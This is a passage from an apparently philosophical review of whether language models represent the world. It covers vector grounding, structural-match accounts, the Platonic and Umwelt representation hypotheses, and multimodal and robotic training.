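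Even the full experiment would be hard to interpret, because "word statistics" can mean many things. "Sydney" may appear more often with "Australia", but "Canberra" is surely the more likely word after "the capital of Australia is". A model that had learned only which words follow that phrase would match the facts about capitals better than it matched the simple counts, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it was exploiting the facts. A fairer test would use questions that most writers get wrong, or facts that have recently changed, because the true answer would then differ even from the most likely next word.

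### Other ways for text to be about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, require, like Dretske, that a state carry information about a thing and that selection or training preserve the state because it carries that information, rather than requiring a match in structure. The information can come through a long chain. People learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments, and a language model learns about everything from what people write. Williams doubts that the chain is reliable enough, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby.

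The two accounts nearly agree about training. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take human feedback as the clearest case of training that lets a model represent the world, because it can preserve states that help the model give accurate answers. They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough, especially in a closed domain such as a board game, where tracking the board is a good way to predict legal moves. But on their account, a single state could be about Warsaw even if its relations to other states matched nothing. Their account therefore supports the claim that language models represent the world, but not the claim that the models' structure represents it.

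Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are more confident. They list five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including matching the target's structure and arising through selection, and argue that language models meet all five. They think a model trained to predict the next word can still represent the world, because doing so can help it predict text. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better if it had some grasp of physics.

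Part of their evidence about structure comes from an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples that labelled the position of the 1 in words. After seeing only examples from the north and east, the model could label positions in the south and west. It could also do this when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their usual positions. Once the examples had linked some of the words to the grid, the relations among the words were enough for the model to place the rest.

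This is better evidence than a correlation, because the model succeeded at a task that seems to require those relations. But it does not favour the view that the model represents the world over the view that it represents only language. "North" is opposite "south" in English usage as well as on the ground, so a model that had learned only the usage would have the same advantage.

Goldstein and Levinstein also defend the octopus by comparing it to scientists, who infer things they cannot see from their effects. A clever enough octopus might likewise infer what sort of world would produce the messages it receives. They cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks were given only the sequences, but the geometry of their activations matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states.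 This shows that a network can recover a hidden source from the source's outputs. But the source of human writing includes the writers, with their mistakes, jokes and lies, and a model that recovered it might represent what people say about islands better than it represents islands. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus represents a catapult that one of the islanders has invented.

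### Models of a body of text

The term "language model" suggests another answer, that these systems model language. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025) argues that they model only the text they were trained on, not the abilities of the people who wrote it. Klein argues that human language requires formats with more structure than a list, and that a transformer's activations support at most the structure of a list. In "the keys to the cabinet rust", for example, the subject of the verb is "keys", but the word next to the verb is "cabinet". A tree diagram can put "keys" closer to the verb, whereas a list can only put one word after another.

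There is some evidence against this. In 2020, Christopher Manning and colleagues found a space within BERT's activations in which the distances between words match their distances in linguists' tree diagrams. Klein could reply that this doesn't show that BERT has a representation in the format of a tree. On Klein's view, a format depends on which operations a system can perform, so something has the format of a tree only if the system can use it as one. The disagreement is again over whether the network uses a structure that researchers can find in it.

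Klein grants that language models represent the world, and compares language to a machine that people built to turn old text into new text. In this comparison, people and transformers have both learned to run the machine, but by different means. The paper is an archived draft that Klein is "not entirely happy with", though Klein stands by its general argument.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* (2025), applies theories of scientific models to the same question. If similarity determined the target, Ruyant argues, a language model would represent a jumble of grammar, facts, anecdotes and its makers' preferences. If users' intentions determined it, nobody could misuse a model, for example by using a map of one city to get around another. Ruyant therefore holds that norms of appropriate use determine the target. By those norms, a language model represents a class of suitable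 texts, which its makers define by selecting the training data and rewarding some answers over others. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction. The model helps the user work out how an imaginary exchange would go, and its words become a real e-mail or essay only when a person adopts them.

Ruyant gives several reasons for denying that the outputs are directly about the world. One is that tokens are often meaningless fragments. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and nothing in the world corresponds to "ired". This argument is weak, since the letters of "town" don't stand for parts of a town either. A better reason is that developers trained the models on texts, not on measurements of the world. But developers now also train for factual accuracy, and people routinely ask chatbots factual questions. If norms come from developers and established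 practice, as Ruyant says, the norms may be changing. Ruyant regards much of this use as misuse that vendors encourage, so the dispute is partly about whose norms count.

Ruyant and Williams can also both be right, because they are asking about different vehicles. Ruyant is asking about the whole model, which people use, and Williams is asking about a set of states inside the model, which later layers use. If a programmer built a chess program to model how a particular champion plays, a variable inside the program would still stand for the current board.

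### Whether models converge on one world

If a text model and an image model trained without captions arranged things in the same way, word statistics would seem a poor explanation, because the image model was never trained on words. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable networks of many kinds are converging on the same representation. They called this the **Platonic representation hypothesis**, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, sentences and photographs are both shadows of one world, and networks grow more alike as they learn to represent that world.

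A common way to compare two models' structures is to count the neighbours they share. Suppose the three items nearest to "lion" are tiger, leopard and cat in one model, and tiger, leopard and dog in the other. The models share two of the three neighbours, so the score for "lion" is 0.67. The overall score for the two models is the average over many items.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Other papers have narrowed down what the models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes an "Aristotelian" view, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises as convergence on local structures that matter to the task. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that more capable models are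 also similar in how separate clusters connect into a whole, but that the similarity weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. The shared structure is therefore rather like the London Underground map, which shows how the stations connect but not how far apart they are.

Some of the similarity between models may not come from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with a measure called CKA, which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities. Untrained models with random weights scored higher than trained ones, so much of the similarity comes from the design of the networks. The trained models were also far more similar before they had reached an answer (0.875) than afterwards (0.274).

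The main rival explanation is that the models face similar demands. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that current networks resemble one another, and the human brain, because they share a human *Umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet markings on flowers but cannot see red, and a bigger brain would not give it human vision. The networks share a human *Umwelt* because people took the photographs, chose what to photograph, named the categories and designed the networks. On the Platonic view, differences between capable systems should be errors that shrink as the systems improve. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful, as they are between bees and people.

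Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer a partial test in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. The predicting networks had the same design and were trained for the same task, but received their images through different visual systems. Those whose visual systems were transformers grew more alike in most of the environments, while one that used an older design, ResNet, did not become more like them.

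In the maze, the ResNet version reached the goal in 76 per cent of trials, while three of the versions most similar to the reference network reached it in 72 to 74 per cent. This weakens a possible defence of the Platonic view, that the ResNet version was simply worse, although it was worse in most of the environments. Sharing a world and a task was not enough to make the networks alike. This favours Bosch and colleagues, although the experiment cannot separate the effects of the shared world and the shared task, because all the networks had both.

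A better test would compare networks that learned from the same surroundings for very different purposes, or from data that people did not select, such as a bat's echoes. But even clear support for the Platonic view would not answer Williams. It would show that text and photographs both carry the world's structure, which Williams already accepts, but not that a text model succeeds because it matches the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* similarly argues that, without an account of what determines content, the Platonic hypothesis may count a spurious correlation as a representation.

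### Images, tools and checkable answers

Williams's argument concerns models that process only text, but many current systems also take other inputs. A vision-language model puts a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in the same activation space. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the octopus argument fragile, since such a model has something like senses and is built on much the same principles as a text model. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. Without the right training, a model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels. The by-product problem then returns, as with the layer that distinguished lions from lorries by responding only to grass.

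They also say that attaching a language model to a robot gives the model's own states nothing new to represent if the model only passes instructions to a separate controller. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language, and the robot's posture and movements together. Training then preserves some inner states because they help the robot bring about a result, such as moving a cup to a shelf, and success depends on where the cup ends up, not on what has been written about it.

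In the Polish example, a model that can search the web might find a report of the move and answer "Kraków", even though its own link between Poland and Warsaw has not changed. The answer would be right because of the report, so it would not show that the model's geometry matches the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to another component or to the whole loop of searching and answering.

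Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation or code that must pass a set of tests. This seems a stronger case than human feedback by Williams's standard, because the reward depends on what the code does rather than on what people believe about it. A rater may approve of a convincing program that gives the wrong total, but a good test will fail it. But such checks are easiest to write for mathematics and code, so they do little to make a model's map of Poland accurate. Passing a test also doesn't show how the model succeeded, because a model can sometimes pass by recognising a familiar type of problem. Researchers would still have to alter the match between the model's structure and its target, and see whether more of the programs failed.
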